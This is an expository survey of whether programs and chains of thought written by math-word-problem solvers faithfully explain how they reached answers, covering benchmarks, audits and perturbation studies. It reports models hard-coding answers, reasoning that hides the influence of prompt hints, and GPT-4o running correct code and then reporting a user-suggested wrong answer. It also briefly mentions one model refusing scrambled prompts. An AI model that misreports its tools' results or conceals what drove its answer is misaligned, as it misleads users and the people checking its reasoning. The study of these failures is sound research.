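Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, name four criteria that they consider jointly necessary for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation. Applied to a solver that returns the interpreter's result, they come out like this:

| Criterion | What it requires | From program to answer | From problem to program |
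|---|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step would change the conclusion | Not guaranteed, but easy to test by editing a step and rerunning | Open |
| Causal dependence | The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning | Guaranteed | Open |
| Completeness | The explanation includes every factor that was critical | Guaranteed | Open |
| Soundness | The reasoning follows the proper standards, such as logical correctness | Guaranteed for the arithmetic | Open, since the operations may not fit the story |

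Two examples from Barez and colleagues show why these guarantees are useful. Both involve the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, a model may copy the 32 into its chain of thought and its answer without mentioning the hint. An interpreter that runs 5 + 12 + 13 returns 30 regardless of the hint. The hint could change the result only by changing the program, and researchers can test whether it does.

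In the other example, a model miscalculates the third side as 16 and later uses the correct 13 with no step that corrects the mistake, so its written steps don't lead to its answer. A program can't switch values without such a step. If it sets the third side to 16, it returns a perimeter of 33.

Executing the program guarantees none of the four criteria for the network's choice of program. MathQA's count of typical phrases, for instance, is a critical factor that does not appear in the program. Whether this counts against the solver depends on what the program is supposed to explain. The program explains very well how the system got from (3 × 12) − 10 to 26, but it has not yet met any of the criteria as an explanation of how a neural network solved a word problem. Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness is closer to this second use, because it refers to the model's underlying computation.

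They also tried to find out how many researchers treat chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the subject, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, and had GPT-4o classify them from excerpts. It classified 21.7% as resting a method or a safety argument on that assumption. This figure is probably too high, because when the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand, they rejected 10 that GPT-4o had counted. At its overall rate, GPT-4o would have counted about 22 in a sample of that size. The audit covers reasoning written in words and doesn't measure how many papers make the same claim for expression trees.

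### Checking an answer and explaining a model

A defender of program-writing solvers can reply that users often don't need to know where a program came from, because they can check it, correct it and run it again. Barez and colleagues report a similar view about chain of thought. If a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justifies it with textbook medicine, the justification could still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. But Barez and colleagues worry that doctors may come to trust the model too much, and that the justification could mask systematic errors.

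The reply is strong for math problems, where checking is comparatively easy. Lyu and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers on GSM8K. In 49 of them, the model had written a wrong subquestion, which they say a user could often fix by editing or deleting it. In another 24, the subquestion was right but the code was wrong. Another 12 came from misreading the problem. In one of these, Martin loses 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gains 1.75 if he eats doughnuts, and the task is to find the difference in his weight after 5 weeks. The right calculation is (1.25 + 1.75) × 5 = 15, but the model's program failed to give the loss and the gain opposite signs. A reader can correct the sign and rerun the program without knowing why the model got it wrong.

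However, that repairs only one program. The network is unchanged and may make the same mistake in the next problem about gains and losses. To predict whether it will, or to fix the network, someone would need to know whether it represented the direction of each change but lost that information while writing the code, or never represented it at all, and the program would look the same in both cases.

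Some definitions of a good explanation depend only on whether it passes a check. *TRUE* (2026) calls an explanation trustworthy if an independent executor can get the correct answer from it without seeing the problem. The pen tree passes whether the story-tracking solver or the word-matching solver wrote it, because the test evaluates only the solution. Translations can also be checked without examining the solver. Singh and colleagues trained a separate language model to judge, from the problem and the translation alone, whether the two match. It scored 0.961, where guessing would score 0.5. This is useful for catching wrong programs, but it provides no evidence about how the original model wrote them.

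Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their conclusion, where they describe the Translation stage as "still opaque". The University of Pennsylvania's *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* project page lists making that stage more interpretable as an open challenge.

### Moxia: leaving less to the network

One response is to leave fewer decisions to the network. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a system with 5,741 routes, each for one form of math problem. A route has a text pattern that recognises the form, a prompt for a language model, and a handler, which is ordinary code written for that form. About three-quarters of the routes (4,356) don't call the model at all, because the handler can parse the problem directly. On the rest, the model usually just copies the relevant facts into a fixed format. The handler derives the answer and records each step as it performs it, and a separate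 program turns the record into prose. That program has no access to the problem or to a language model, so it can't add a step that the handler didn't perform.

One of Bruno's examples asks in how many ways 7 people can sit at a round table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are neighbours. The language model contributes only n = 7 and k = 3. The handler seats the other 4 people first, in 3! = 6 ways, which leaves 4 gaps. It then places the remaining three in separate gaps, in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, and multiplies to get 144. The solution starts with the other 4 people because the handler's code follows that order for every problem of this form. We have no comparable explanation for the minus sign in a neural solver's tree.

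Moxia correctly answered 4,780 of the 5,000 test problems in the MATH benchmark and declined the other 220. For 1,996 of the correct answers, it didn't call a language model, and ordinary code handled every step from problem to answer. But Bruno designed the routes with these test problems in view, and says the result measures how many forms of problem the system covers, not how well it would do on new problems.

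Word problems like the one about pens are harder for Moxia. Its specialised routes rarely apply, so it falls back on two general ones, where the model has to turn the story into equations or arithmetic for the software to solve. The model is therefore choosing the operations again, much as models do in other program-writing solvers. On GSM8K, Moxia answered 1,100 of 1,319 problems and got 929 of those right.

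Bruno writes that when the model produces a plausible but wrong set of equations, the problem is "solved faithfully and wrongly". Formal proof doesn't help with this. Lean has checked a theorem for 3,142 of Moxia's correct answers on MATH, but each theorem assumes that the model's transcription is correct. If the model transcribed the pen problem as 3 × (12 − 10), Lean could confirm that the result is 6.

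## What the generated programs show when they are read

Reading a program might show how the network chose it, which running it cannot do. The program could contain a step that makes sense only to someone who has followed the story, or lack a step that the calculation needs. Researchers have looked for such signs by comparing solvers' explanations with ones people wrote, and by sorting large numbers of programs according to how much of the calculation they contain.

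### Named formulas in the tree

Even a correct tree can be hard to understand. To find the area of a flat ring with an outer radius of 5 m and an inner radius of 3 m, an ordinary solver writes 5 × 5 × 3.14 − 3 × 3 × 3.14, a tree of eleven nodes with no mention of circles. Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Sequence to General Tree*, call such trees "lengthy and uninterpretable". Their solver, S2G, can instead write circle_area(5) − circle_area(3), which has five nodes and gives the same answer, 50.24.

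S2G builds its trees from the root down, much as GTS does, but a node's symbol determines how many branches it has. A number has none, an operator has two, and a formula has one for each quantity it needs, such as the three dimensions of a box. The researchers collected 1,398 geometry problems and annotated 604 of them with formulas from a list of 11.

The name helps a reader see why the 5 appears twice and what the 3.14 is for. It is less informative about the network, which learns to write circle_area from annotated trees just as it learns to write a multiplication sign. The network could choose the formula just because the text contains the words "circular" and "area". Tsai and colleagues kept 569 problems that contain geometry words but don't need a formula. In one, a rectangular swimming pool has a perimeter of 300 m, with a chair every 10 m, and the answer is 300 / 10 = 30. S2G solved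 54.79% of the whole collection and GTS solved 51.01%, but an overall score doesn't show how often such words misled the solver. The researchers think S2G did better because shorter trees are easier to generate. That would explain the accuracy, but they didn't test whether the trees were more interpretable.

### Formulas attached to a finished tree

*LogicSolver* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2022) keeps the ordinary arithmetic tree and attaches a formula to each operation to explain it. Its dataset, InterMWP, has 11,495 problems annotated from a set of 210 formulas. In one problem, 4 trees are planted along a 30-metre road, including one at each end, and the task is to find the distance between neighbouring trees. The solution is 30 / (4 − 1) = 10. The 1 isn't in the problem text, but the formula attached to the subtraction explains it: the number of gaps is the number of points, counting both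 ends, minus 1.

The paper's abstract describes the solver as generating the expression and the formulas "simultaneously". The design is more sequential than that:

1. A retriever picks the three formulas that look most relevant, and the system adds them to the problem text.
2. A GTS decoder writes the tree, with a goal vector for each node.
3. A separate network, the logic generator, takes the goal vector of each operation, reads the problem text again, and picks the most probable of the 210 formulas.

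By the third step the decoder has already predicted the operation, and the system doesn't pass the formula back to it. A different formula couldn't have changed the tree, so these explanations are post-hoc by design. Yang and colleagues also attached the logic generator to older solvers that were designed without such explanations, including GTS and Graph2Tree.

The logic generator has one advantage over a module that sees only the problem and the finished expression tree, because its input includes the vector from which the decoder predicted the operation. If it could pick the right formula from that vector alone, that would be some evidence that the vector represented the gaps between the trees in the problem, and not just the choice of subtraction. But it also reads the problem text, and could be getting the formula from there.

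The network reads the three retrieved formulas before it writes the tree. With them, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.4%. But with three formulas chosen at random it was 81.5%, so relevance may account for less than half of a small gain. The system can also display a formula that wasn't among the three, so the network may not have had the displayed formula when it wrote the tree.

Reading the trees showed that a solver can reach the right answer through an unreasonable expression, which the answer alone would hide. In one problem, a rope 2 decimetres long goes round a table exactly twice, and the solver must find the table's perimeter. The correct tree divides the length by the number of circuits, but dividing by a constant 2 that isn't taken from the story gives the same answer. Annotators listed as many reasonable expressions as they could for the test problems. LogicSolver gave the right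 answer to 82.4% of these problems but wrote a listed expression for only 79.7%. About 3% of its right answers therefore came from expressions that weren't on the list, though the annotators may have missed a few reasonable ones.

### Explanations that the solver uses

The solver in *EPT-X* (Kim, Ki and colleagues, 2022) writes its explanation before its equations. It first describes each number and unknown. For a problem in which Tom has 12 coins, all quarters and nickels, worth $2.20 in total, it should describe the 12 as the total number of coins and x as the number of quarters. It then turns these descriptions into sentences and generates the equations from those sentences and the original problem. The explanations can therefore affect the solution, unlike LogicSolver's.

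Kim and colleagues scored plausibility by comparing the solver's descriptions with ones people had written. One of their measures, BLEU-4, counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. On the development set, a group of 365 problems held back from training, EPT-X scored 60.07. One person's descriptions, compared with other people's, scored 57.16, so by this measure EPT-X's wording was closer to people's than one person's was to others'. But when human coders read its descriptions for the same problems and judged whether they fitted the story, they accepted only 45.8%. These results can differ because a description can have nearly all the right words but refer to the wrong person. In 58.5% of the 118 incorrect problems that the researchers examined, the descriptions failed to distinguish between similar things, such as Heather's weight and Emily's.

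The researchers tested faithfulness by removing part of the network's input before it wrote the equations, then counting the edits needed to turn the new equations into the old ones. On the test set, removing the explanations changed the equations by 6.56 edits on average, which suggests that the network relied on the explanations. This number may overstate this reliance, because the network had always had explanations during training and might write odd equations without them. Removing the original problem but keeping the explanations changed the equations by 1.19 edits. The researchers had wanted fewer than one, so they concluded that the explanations left out some of the information the network used.

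Replacing the explanations with human ones raised accuracy from 69.59% to 85.21%. This is a better sign that the explanations matter, so the equations depend on the explanations' content and not just their presence.

The researchers also trained a version that reads only the explanations when it writes the equations, and they regard it as faithful by definition. This is a weaker form of the argument from execution, because a neural network replaces the interpreter and we don't know how it gets from the explanations to the equations. This version solved 62.19% of the problems. A version that ignores the explanations solved 73.70%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to choose that one.

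In another check, coders wrote equations from EPT-X's explanations alone and counted an explanation as faithful if their equations matched the solver's. The equations matched for 55.1% of the problems. This measures how often people reached the same equations from the explanation, but the network might use the same words quite differently.

### Why agreement with people measures plausibility

LogicSolver reports a score called logic accuracy, which counts a solution as correct only if the expression is right and every formula matches the annotation. The solver scored 76.0%, which means that about 95% of its correct expressions came with the expected formulas. This does not necessarily show that the solver reasoned with those formulas.

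However, the annotators described the problems, not the solver. Their annotations would be the same for any network, so two networks with the same output would get the same score. For example, the story-tracking and word-matching solvers from earlier both write (3 × 12) − 10 for the pens. If both label the multiplication "total = pens per box × boxes", both get full marks.

The score can also penalise a faithful explanation. Suppose a third solver represents an opened box and two full ones, writes (12 − 10) + (2 × 12), and describes the first part as the pens left in the open box. If the annotators had thought only of subtracting the sale from the total, this accurate description would count as wrong.

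Agreement with human annotation therefore measures plausibility, which is worth measuring if the explanation is for a pupil who wants to learn to solve the problem.

### Sorting programs by the work they contain

Audits of code test whether the program contains the calculation at all, which is a more basic question. The argument from execution applies fully to a program that consists of the line "return 26", but that program doesn't show how 26 follows from the facts about the pens.

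Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, audited programs by five language models. They read a sample of 300 and then sorted programs into six classes, according to whether and how they applied mathematical rules:

| Class | What the program does | Grounded in mathematical rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Calls a library function for a mathematical concept | Yes |
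| Primitive | Uses basic operations, because the problem needs nothing more | Yes |
| From scratch | Writes out what a library function would do | Yes |
| Brute force | Tries every possible value | No |
| Disorganized | Mixes incoherent steps, often with unused or undefined variables | No |
| No logic | Returns a result without the steps that lead to it | No |

The usual pen program would be primitive. A simple example of a program without logic is one that has to find the least common multiple of 3 and 2:

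```
def solution():
    x = 6 # lcm of 3 and 2
    return x
```

The answer is correct, and the comment correctly describes it, but the interpreter has nothing to calculate.

To classify the rest, two of the researchers labelled 300 programs line by line. They trained a small classifier on 210 of them, using only counts of features such as function calls, operators, loops and unused variables. On the other 90, its labels matched the human labels 81% of the time, compared with 73% for o3-mini, a language model that read the programs. The classifier correctly identified only 68% of the programs without logic, so the shares it gives are approximate.

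The audit used problems from ASDiv, a set of school problems. It left out the simple ones and kept those that needed skills such as finding common multiples or solving systems of equations. The share of programs not grounded in mathematical rules was 7% for Qwen2.5, 14% for GPT-4o-mini, 26% for GPT-4, 29% for StarCoder2 and 43% for Llama 3.1.

*Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow, 2025), the published version of the audit, counts exhaustive searches as "unsound reasoning". These brute-force programs made up 26 of Llama 3.1's 43 percentage points of unsound reasoning and 20 of GPT-4's 26, so the 43% doesn't show how often Llama 3.1 hid its work. A search that tries every candidate and tests each one correctly will find the answer, and a reader can see exactly how. If anything, a search suggests that the network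 didn't already have the answer. The programs that matter most here are those without logic, which were 16% of StarCoder2's.

A program in one of the grounded classes can still leave out part of the work. In an example from the researchers' labelling guidelines, a problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers that add up to 12, one twice as large as the other. The program sets x to 4 and y to 8, then calls a library function to get 4. The call applies a genuine mathematical concept, but the program doesn't show how the network found the two numbers. The guidelines flag lines that set values this way as calculated by the model itself. The researchers examined 20 primitive programs by Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2 for errors, and 8 had failed because the model filled in a step like this incorrectly.

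Readers sometimes need mathematics to tell whether a program does the work of solving the problem. One program finds the least common multiple of 4 and 13 by multiplying them, with a comment that they are co-prime, meaning they share no factor above 1. The researchers labelled it as having no logic, despite the multiplication. Multiplying gives the right result only because the numbers are co-prime, and the program doesn't check that they are.

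The researchers gave three of the models harder problems from MATH500, a set that includes competition questions. The number of conceptual programs halved, while brute-force programs and programs without logic doubled. StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5 often returned the answer directly, and GPT-4o-mini often worked the problem out in comments instead of code. The classifier was trained only on ASDiv programs, so it may have been less accurate on the MATH500 programs.

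Al-Khalili and colleagues think the models had memorised many of the answers that their programs returned without any logic. They cite StarCoder2's results on ASDiv, where it got 61.5% of these answers right, compared with 48% when it called a library function. But the model might have skipped the steps mainly on easier problems, or calculated the answers internally. The program would contain the same constant whether the model had memorised the answer or calculated it.

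### How often models hard-code the answer

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon an Input*, found much more hard-coding. They used the Program of Thoughts method to prompt Gemini 2.0 Flash to write programs for 30 sets of problems, and had a language model judge which problems could be solved by executing a non-trivial program. On the 17 sets where it judged most problems solvable this way, over half of Gemini's outputs had the answer hard-coded.

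One question, from a set about images, is how many large things are in front of one object and behind another. The program begins by setting two counts to zero. Several lines of comments then describe what is in the image, and the program changes the counts to 2 and 1. The output is 3, but the correct answer is 1. The network did all the looking and counting either in the comments or before it wrote them.

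Most of the 17 sets aren't mathematical, and include tasks such as sorting words and working out who is lying. The rate of hard-coding varied greatly across the 17 sets. The table below covers six sets that involve numbers or mathematics, including four groups of problems from OmniMath, an Olympiad-level collection. It gives the share of Program of Thoughts outputs that contained non-trivial code and the share of problems that the language model classified as suitable for a program.

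| Problems | Suitable for a program | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 99.5% | 98.1% | 66.2% | 93.1% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 100% | 87.5% | 86.2% | 72.5% |
| OmniMath 1 | 99.5% | 57.5% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| OmniMath 2 | 83.5% | 46.9% | 63.1% | 56.9% |
| OmniMath 3 | 41.0% | 15.6% | 35.6% | 36.9% |
| OmniMath 4 | 30.5% | 16.2% | 28.7% | 31.2% |

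On multistep arithmetic, probably the closest task to a word problem, most programs did contain a calculation. The numbers for the last two OmniMath groups are low partly because many of the problems don't suit a program. That doesn't explain the first group, where nearly every problem was suitable but only 57.5% of Gemini's outputs had non-trivial code.

o4-mini is a reasoning model, which produces a long chain of thought before it responds. It could finish a calculation there and put only the result in the program. This may be why it wrote less non-trivial code than the others for multistep arithmetic, but it didn't do so consistently across the six sets.

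These percentages describe models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may behave quite differently. However, Hwang and colleagues still described hard-coding as a recurring fault in 2026.

A hard-coded answer is good evidence that the answer came from somewhere other than the program's code. The network might have calculated it in its activations, in an earlier chain of thought or in the comments, or remembered it from training. But even when the code does contain the calculation, the network may already have done it elsewhere.

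### Rejecting programs with hard-coded answers

Stein and colleagues built a system called PIPS to get better programs out of the same models. For some problems it doesn't write a program at all, because it first has the model estimate whether code or chain of thought is more likely to succeed. If it chooses code, it works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the relevant data from the problem. For the pens, this might be boxes = 3, pens_per_box = 12 and pens_sold = 10.
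2. The model writes a program that takes these data as its input.
3. An evaluator, made up of a language model and an interpreter, checks the program. If it finds a fault, the model revises the program or the data and the evaluator checks again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The most important check is whether the program uses its input to calculate the answer. A program that calculates boxes × pens_per_box − pens_sold passes this check, but one that only returns 26 does not. Other checks look for bugs, errors in the extracted data, results in the wrong format and needlessly complicated code. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, PIPS reduced undesirable programs on the algorithmic tasks by 65.1% compared with Program of Thoughts. This figure covers several faults, including hard-coded answers, syntax errors and unfinished code.

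Some of the PIPS programs must have done more than restate the answer that Program of Thoughts had hard-coded. On the 1,138 problems where Program of Thoughts hard-coded the answer and PIPS did not, PIPS's accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher, so it reached a different answer on at least 5.2% of them. We can't tell from the accuracy gain whether the rest of the programs also did more than restate the answer.

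The checks can even lead the model to write a program that fits an answer it already has. When the model revises a program, its prompt includes the earlier versions and the evaluator's comments on them. If its first attempt at the pen problem was "return 26", the prompt for its second attempt contains 26. The model can then find an expression that equals 26, such as (3 × 12) − 10, which will pass. One check is whether the output is sensible, so the evaluator may also reject a program partly because of its answer.

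A close reading can sometimes reveal that a program doesn't solve the problem the way it appears to. Stein and colleagues give an example from PIPS, again about an image. The question asks for the colour of a tiny shiny object behind a big ball. The ball is to the right of a big metallic thing, which is behind a big brown cube. The program receives a list of nine objects, each with a colour, material, shape, size and horizontal position. It searches the list in several steps and returns the correct answer, "brown".

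But the steps don't match the question. The program uses the same comparison of horizontal positions for "behind" as for "to the right of". The ball should be to the right of the metallic thing, which is at position 5.0, but the program picks one at 1.5. It then looks for a tiny shiny sphere, although the question doesn't give the object's shape. It looks as if the network had already found the object in the image and then wrote conditions that would select it.

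The program would still count as non-trivial, because it uses its input and doesn't hard-code the answer. Our only reason to suspect it is that its steps conflict with the question.

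## What happens when the problem or the prompt is changed

Even when a solver's tree fits the question, researchers can test how the solver chose it by changing the problem. If the tree reflects the solver's reading of the story, it should change when the meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. In the pens problem, the minus sign should become a plus if the shop buys 10 pens instead of selling them, but mentioning the sale before the boxes should make no difference. Researchers can also delete something the calculation depends on, such as the question. The text then no longer determines the tree, so a solver that still writes the right tree for the original problem must be getting it from the remaining words.

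Tests like these need only the solver's input and output, so they work even on models whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

### Problems without a question

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, tried this on two English collections of school problems, MAWPS (2,373 problems) and ASDiv-A (1,218). They tested GTS, Graph2Tree and a plain sequence-to-sequence solver, which writes its expression one token at a time. They trained all three on complete problems and removed the question only from the test problems, so the solvers did not have to learn to work without it.

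| Solver | MAWPS | MAWPS, no question | ASDiv-A | ASDiv-A, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 86.7% | 77.4% | 76.9% | 58.7% |
| GTS | 88.5% | 76.2% | 81.2% | 60.7% |
| Graph2Tree | 88.7% | 77.7% | 82.2% | 64.4% |

Always predicting the most common equation form would score only 17.7% on MAWPS and 21.2% on ASDiv-A, so the solvers got much of their accuracy from the stories alone.

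A person could also solve some of these problems without the question. If Jack had 8 pens and gave 3 to Mary, the missing question is probably how many Jack has left. The result shows that the solvers often didn't need the question, but they may still have used it when it was there.

Patel and colleagues' breakdown suggests that Graph2Tree sometimes used the question. With the question restored, it solved 63.3% of the ASDiv-A problems it had failed without it. These newly solved problems make up about 23% of the whole set, and the question clearly affected their trees. Graph2Tree solved about another 60% of the set with or without the question, and for those problems the test doesn't show whether the question contributed.

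### A solver that ignores word order

The researchers also built a solver that had no access to word order. It turns each word into a vector separately, and the decoder starts from the average of these vectors, so "Jack gave Mary 3 pens" and "Mary gave Jack 3 pens" are the same input. The solver still solved 77.9% of MAWPS and 51.2% of ASDiv-A.

The solver's simplicity makes it easier to explain. In most networks, the vector for a word also carries information about its context, so a high attention weight on a word doesn't show that the word itself mattered. In this solver, each vector represents only one word, so the attention weights are a fairly reliable guide to what the decoder used. The decoder usually attended to a single word.

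In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house and goes to 8 houses, and the question is how many letters he delivers. The solver put all its attention on "every" and wrote 3 × 8 = 24, which is correct. The researchers then changed the problem so that John delivers 3 letters at every house and 24 letters in all, and the question is how many houses he visits. The answer is 24 / 3 = 8, but the solver attended to "every" again and wrote 3 × 24 = 72. Someone who saw only the first tree might have thought the solver understood how letters relate to houses.

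The solver could also fail in the opposite way, by changing the operation when a problem was reworded but meant the same thing. Given a box of 10 apples, of which 6 are red and the rest green, it correctly wrote 10 − 6 for the number of green ones. When the text instead said that each apple is either red or green and that 6 are red, it wrote 10 / 6, or 1.67 green apples.

Patel and colleagues argue that a solver this crude can do well on the benchmarks, so a good score doesn't rule out keyword matching. They don't claim that GTS or Graph2Tree choose operations like this. Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues (2022), in *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?*, suggest that crude solvers can do well because the collections of the time were either small or used much the same vocabulary throughout. They also point out that two problems with very similar wording can need entirely different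 mathematics.

### SVAMP

Patel and colleagues then wrote a harder test, SVAMP, by varying 100 one-operation problems from ASDiv-A. It has 1,000 problems, none of which needs more than two operations. In one example, also about pens, Jack has 8, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3.

| What changes | New version | Correct expression |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | How many does Jack have now? | 8 − 3 |
| The question | How many does Mary have now? | 5 + 3 |
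| The events | Mary gives Jack 3. How many does Jack have now? | 8 + 3 |
| The order of the text | The gift comes first, then the starting amounts. How many does Jack have now? | 8 − 3 |

After training on MAWPS and ASDiv-A together, Graph2Tree solved 43.8% of SVAMP, GTS 41.0% and the sequence-to-sequence solver 40.3%. The solver without word order solved 18.3%, not much better than the 11.7% from always predicting the most common equation form.

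Graph2Tree solved 78.3% of the SVAMP problems that contain two numbers, but only 25.4% of those with three. A two-number problem requires little more than choosing the operation and the order of the numbers, whereas a three-number problem may include an irrelevant one, such as Mary's 5 pens when the question is how many Jack has left. Changes to the question reduced accuracy the most. Excluding problems with such changes raised the best solver's accuracy by 13.7 percentage points, while excluding those with superficial changes, such as reordered text or an irrelevant number, raised it by only 4.5 points.

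### How many words a solver needs

In *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, Newcomb and Kalita (2022) deleted whole parts of speech from the test problems to study which parts of the text Patel and colleagues' sequence-to-sequence solver needs. On MAWPS, removing every verb lowered accuracy from about 86% to 81%, and removing every noun and verb lowered it to 55%. With only the numbers left, accuracy was 12%.

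In one problem, Virginia starts with some eggs, Amy takes some away, and the question is how many Virginia ends up with. Without nouns and verbs, the text is "with number0 . number1 away . How many with ?" A person might still guess subtraction from "away", so it isn't so surprising that the solver could cope with such texts. But the person would be guessing from that one word, because there is no longer a story to follow.

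In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly deleted whichever word reduced the solver's confidence least, until the solver gave a wrong answer. For the median problem, they had to delete 68.1% of the words. In one problem, Emily collects some cards and her father gives her more, Bruce has some apples, and the question is how many cards Emily has. The solver still answered correctly when the text had shrunk to "number0 . number1 . Bruce number2 apples ." and failed only when "Bruce" was deleted too.

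Newcomb and Kalita conclude that the solver isn't really reasoning about the events in the story. Their results support a weaker claim, that it often doesn't need to reason about them. The deletion procedure looks for the words the solver can most easily do without, but the solver may still use some of those words when they are present. The confidence scores were also unreliable, as the researchers acknowledge. In the Emily problem, the solver assigned 94% confidence to its wrong answer.

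### Reworded problems and newer models

Language models have since nearly solved SVAMP. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took a sample of 300 SVAMP problems, removed 27 that were badly written and corrected the answers to 3 others. On the remaining 273, OpenAI's o1 made no mistakes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made one and GPT-4o made seven. Faulty problems don't explain most of the older solvers' errors, because only a tenth of the sample was faulty and Graph2Tree had failed on more than half of SVAMP.

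Results on rewording are more mixed and depend heavily on the model. In *MathConstruct* (2025), which uses olympiad-style problems, the accuracy of 12 models hardly changed after GPT-4o reworded the text. But in *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026), small changes to 677 GSM8K problems often led three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to wrong answers. Each change either replaced the characters' names or rewrote the numbers, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars". The models went from a right answer to a wrong one on 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems. Even the best of the three did so on 18.2% of the problems where only the names were changed. *Fragile Reasoning* doesn't report how often a wrong answer became right, so part of this may be general instability.

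Larger models have trouble with damaged text too. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors cut GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90% to 70%. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues scrambled AIME competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to unscramble them. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two smaller open models lost about half. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the prompts.

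These experiments keep the meaning the same. When researchers change the meaning of a familiar problem, some models repeat the familiar solution, much as the solver without word order did with the letters. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) alters a classic puzzle about breeding rabbits by making the first pair permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual solution, the Fibonacci sequence. On altered AIME problems, the researchers looked only at attempts whose early reasoning reflected the new condition. The reasoning model QwQ-32B got 49.2% of these right, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary model of the same size, though the margins of error overlap.

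Models may also fill in information that a problem lacks. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) includes a problem that asks how many questions Olivia got right in a contest where she scored 29 points. With the scoring rule removed, the problem can't be solved, but a model made up point values and gave a number. A program based on those values would still run. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), one model's answer multiplies $275 by a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, which is more than 22 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer shows no sign that the model considered how long a harvest lasts.

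### Why a high score leaves the choice of program open

A model may do well on a test because it has seen the problems before. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the Qwen2.5 models' training data probably included common benchmarks. When given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. Removing the question from such a problem wouldn't test much, because the model could supply the question from memory.

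*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) examines how far to trust this kind of completion test. If a model sees 80% of a problem, the rest may be a short phrase it can guess, such as "Find m+n". Shown that much, seven models completed 6.2% of problems that were too new for any of them to have seen. Shown only 60%, they completed none exactly, so guessing is unlikely to explain the 54.6%. But a low score doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. Two models built on Qwen2.5-Math reproduced almost none of the benchmark, though they may still have benefited from the earlier exposure to it.

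Benchmark leakage still happens. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a model that answers one question from a science test, then writes out the next questions in order with the correct answers.

A model can also depend on something that neither its answers nor its explanations reveal. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. In one problem, 67 classrooms of 66 students need buses with 6 seats, which makes exactly 737 buses. The model calculated 737, explained that there can't be a fraction of a bus, and answered 738. It made this mistake more often when the correct answer had few divisors, and 20% of the time when the correct answer was prime. The explanation gave no sign that the answer's divisors mattered, and the researchers found the pattern only by generating more problems of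 the same kind.

Most of these newer studies score final answers that models reached by reasoning in words. For a solver that writes programs, comparing the programs would be more informative. If a reworded pen problem led a solver to write (12 − 10) + (2 × 12) instead of (3 × 12) − 10, the answer would still be 26, so the solver's accuracy wouldn't change even though it had set up the calculation differently.

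### Suggesting a wrong answer

A prompt can also contain irrelevant material that shouldn't affect the program. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. The hints lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the suggested answers and didn't mention the hints.

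Writing code might help, because the interpreter's result depends only on the program. Another study tested this with GPT-4o on 500 questions from MATH-MC, a multiple-choice version of the MATH benchmark. The model received each question with and without a suggested answer, and reasoned either in words or by writing and running Python.

| Method | No suggestion | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 88.2% | 83% |
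| Python | 95.8% | 90.7% |

Python made the model more accurate, but the suggestion cost it about 5 percentage points either way.

When GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, it had usually written correct code and then misreported the result. One question asks for the probability that a random choice of 4 students from a class of 28 includes at least two of the top three in geography. The code correctly returned about 0.0452, which is 37/819, but GPT-4o converted this to the suggested answer, 51/3448, which is about 0.0148. The program solves the problem correctly but doesn't explain the answer the user received. Models also sometimes override correct results without a misleading prompt, as in the cases *When to Trust Tools?* labels "Tool Ignored".

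The researchers found only one case in which the code itself led to the suggested answer. In that problem, 3 red and 3 blue lava lamps are placed in a random row, and 3 of them are switched on at random. The task is to find the probability that the leftmost lamp and the leftmost lit lamp are both red. GPT-4o's code treated two dependent events as independent and returned 0.5, which matched the suggested 1/2 instead of the correct answer, 7/20.

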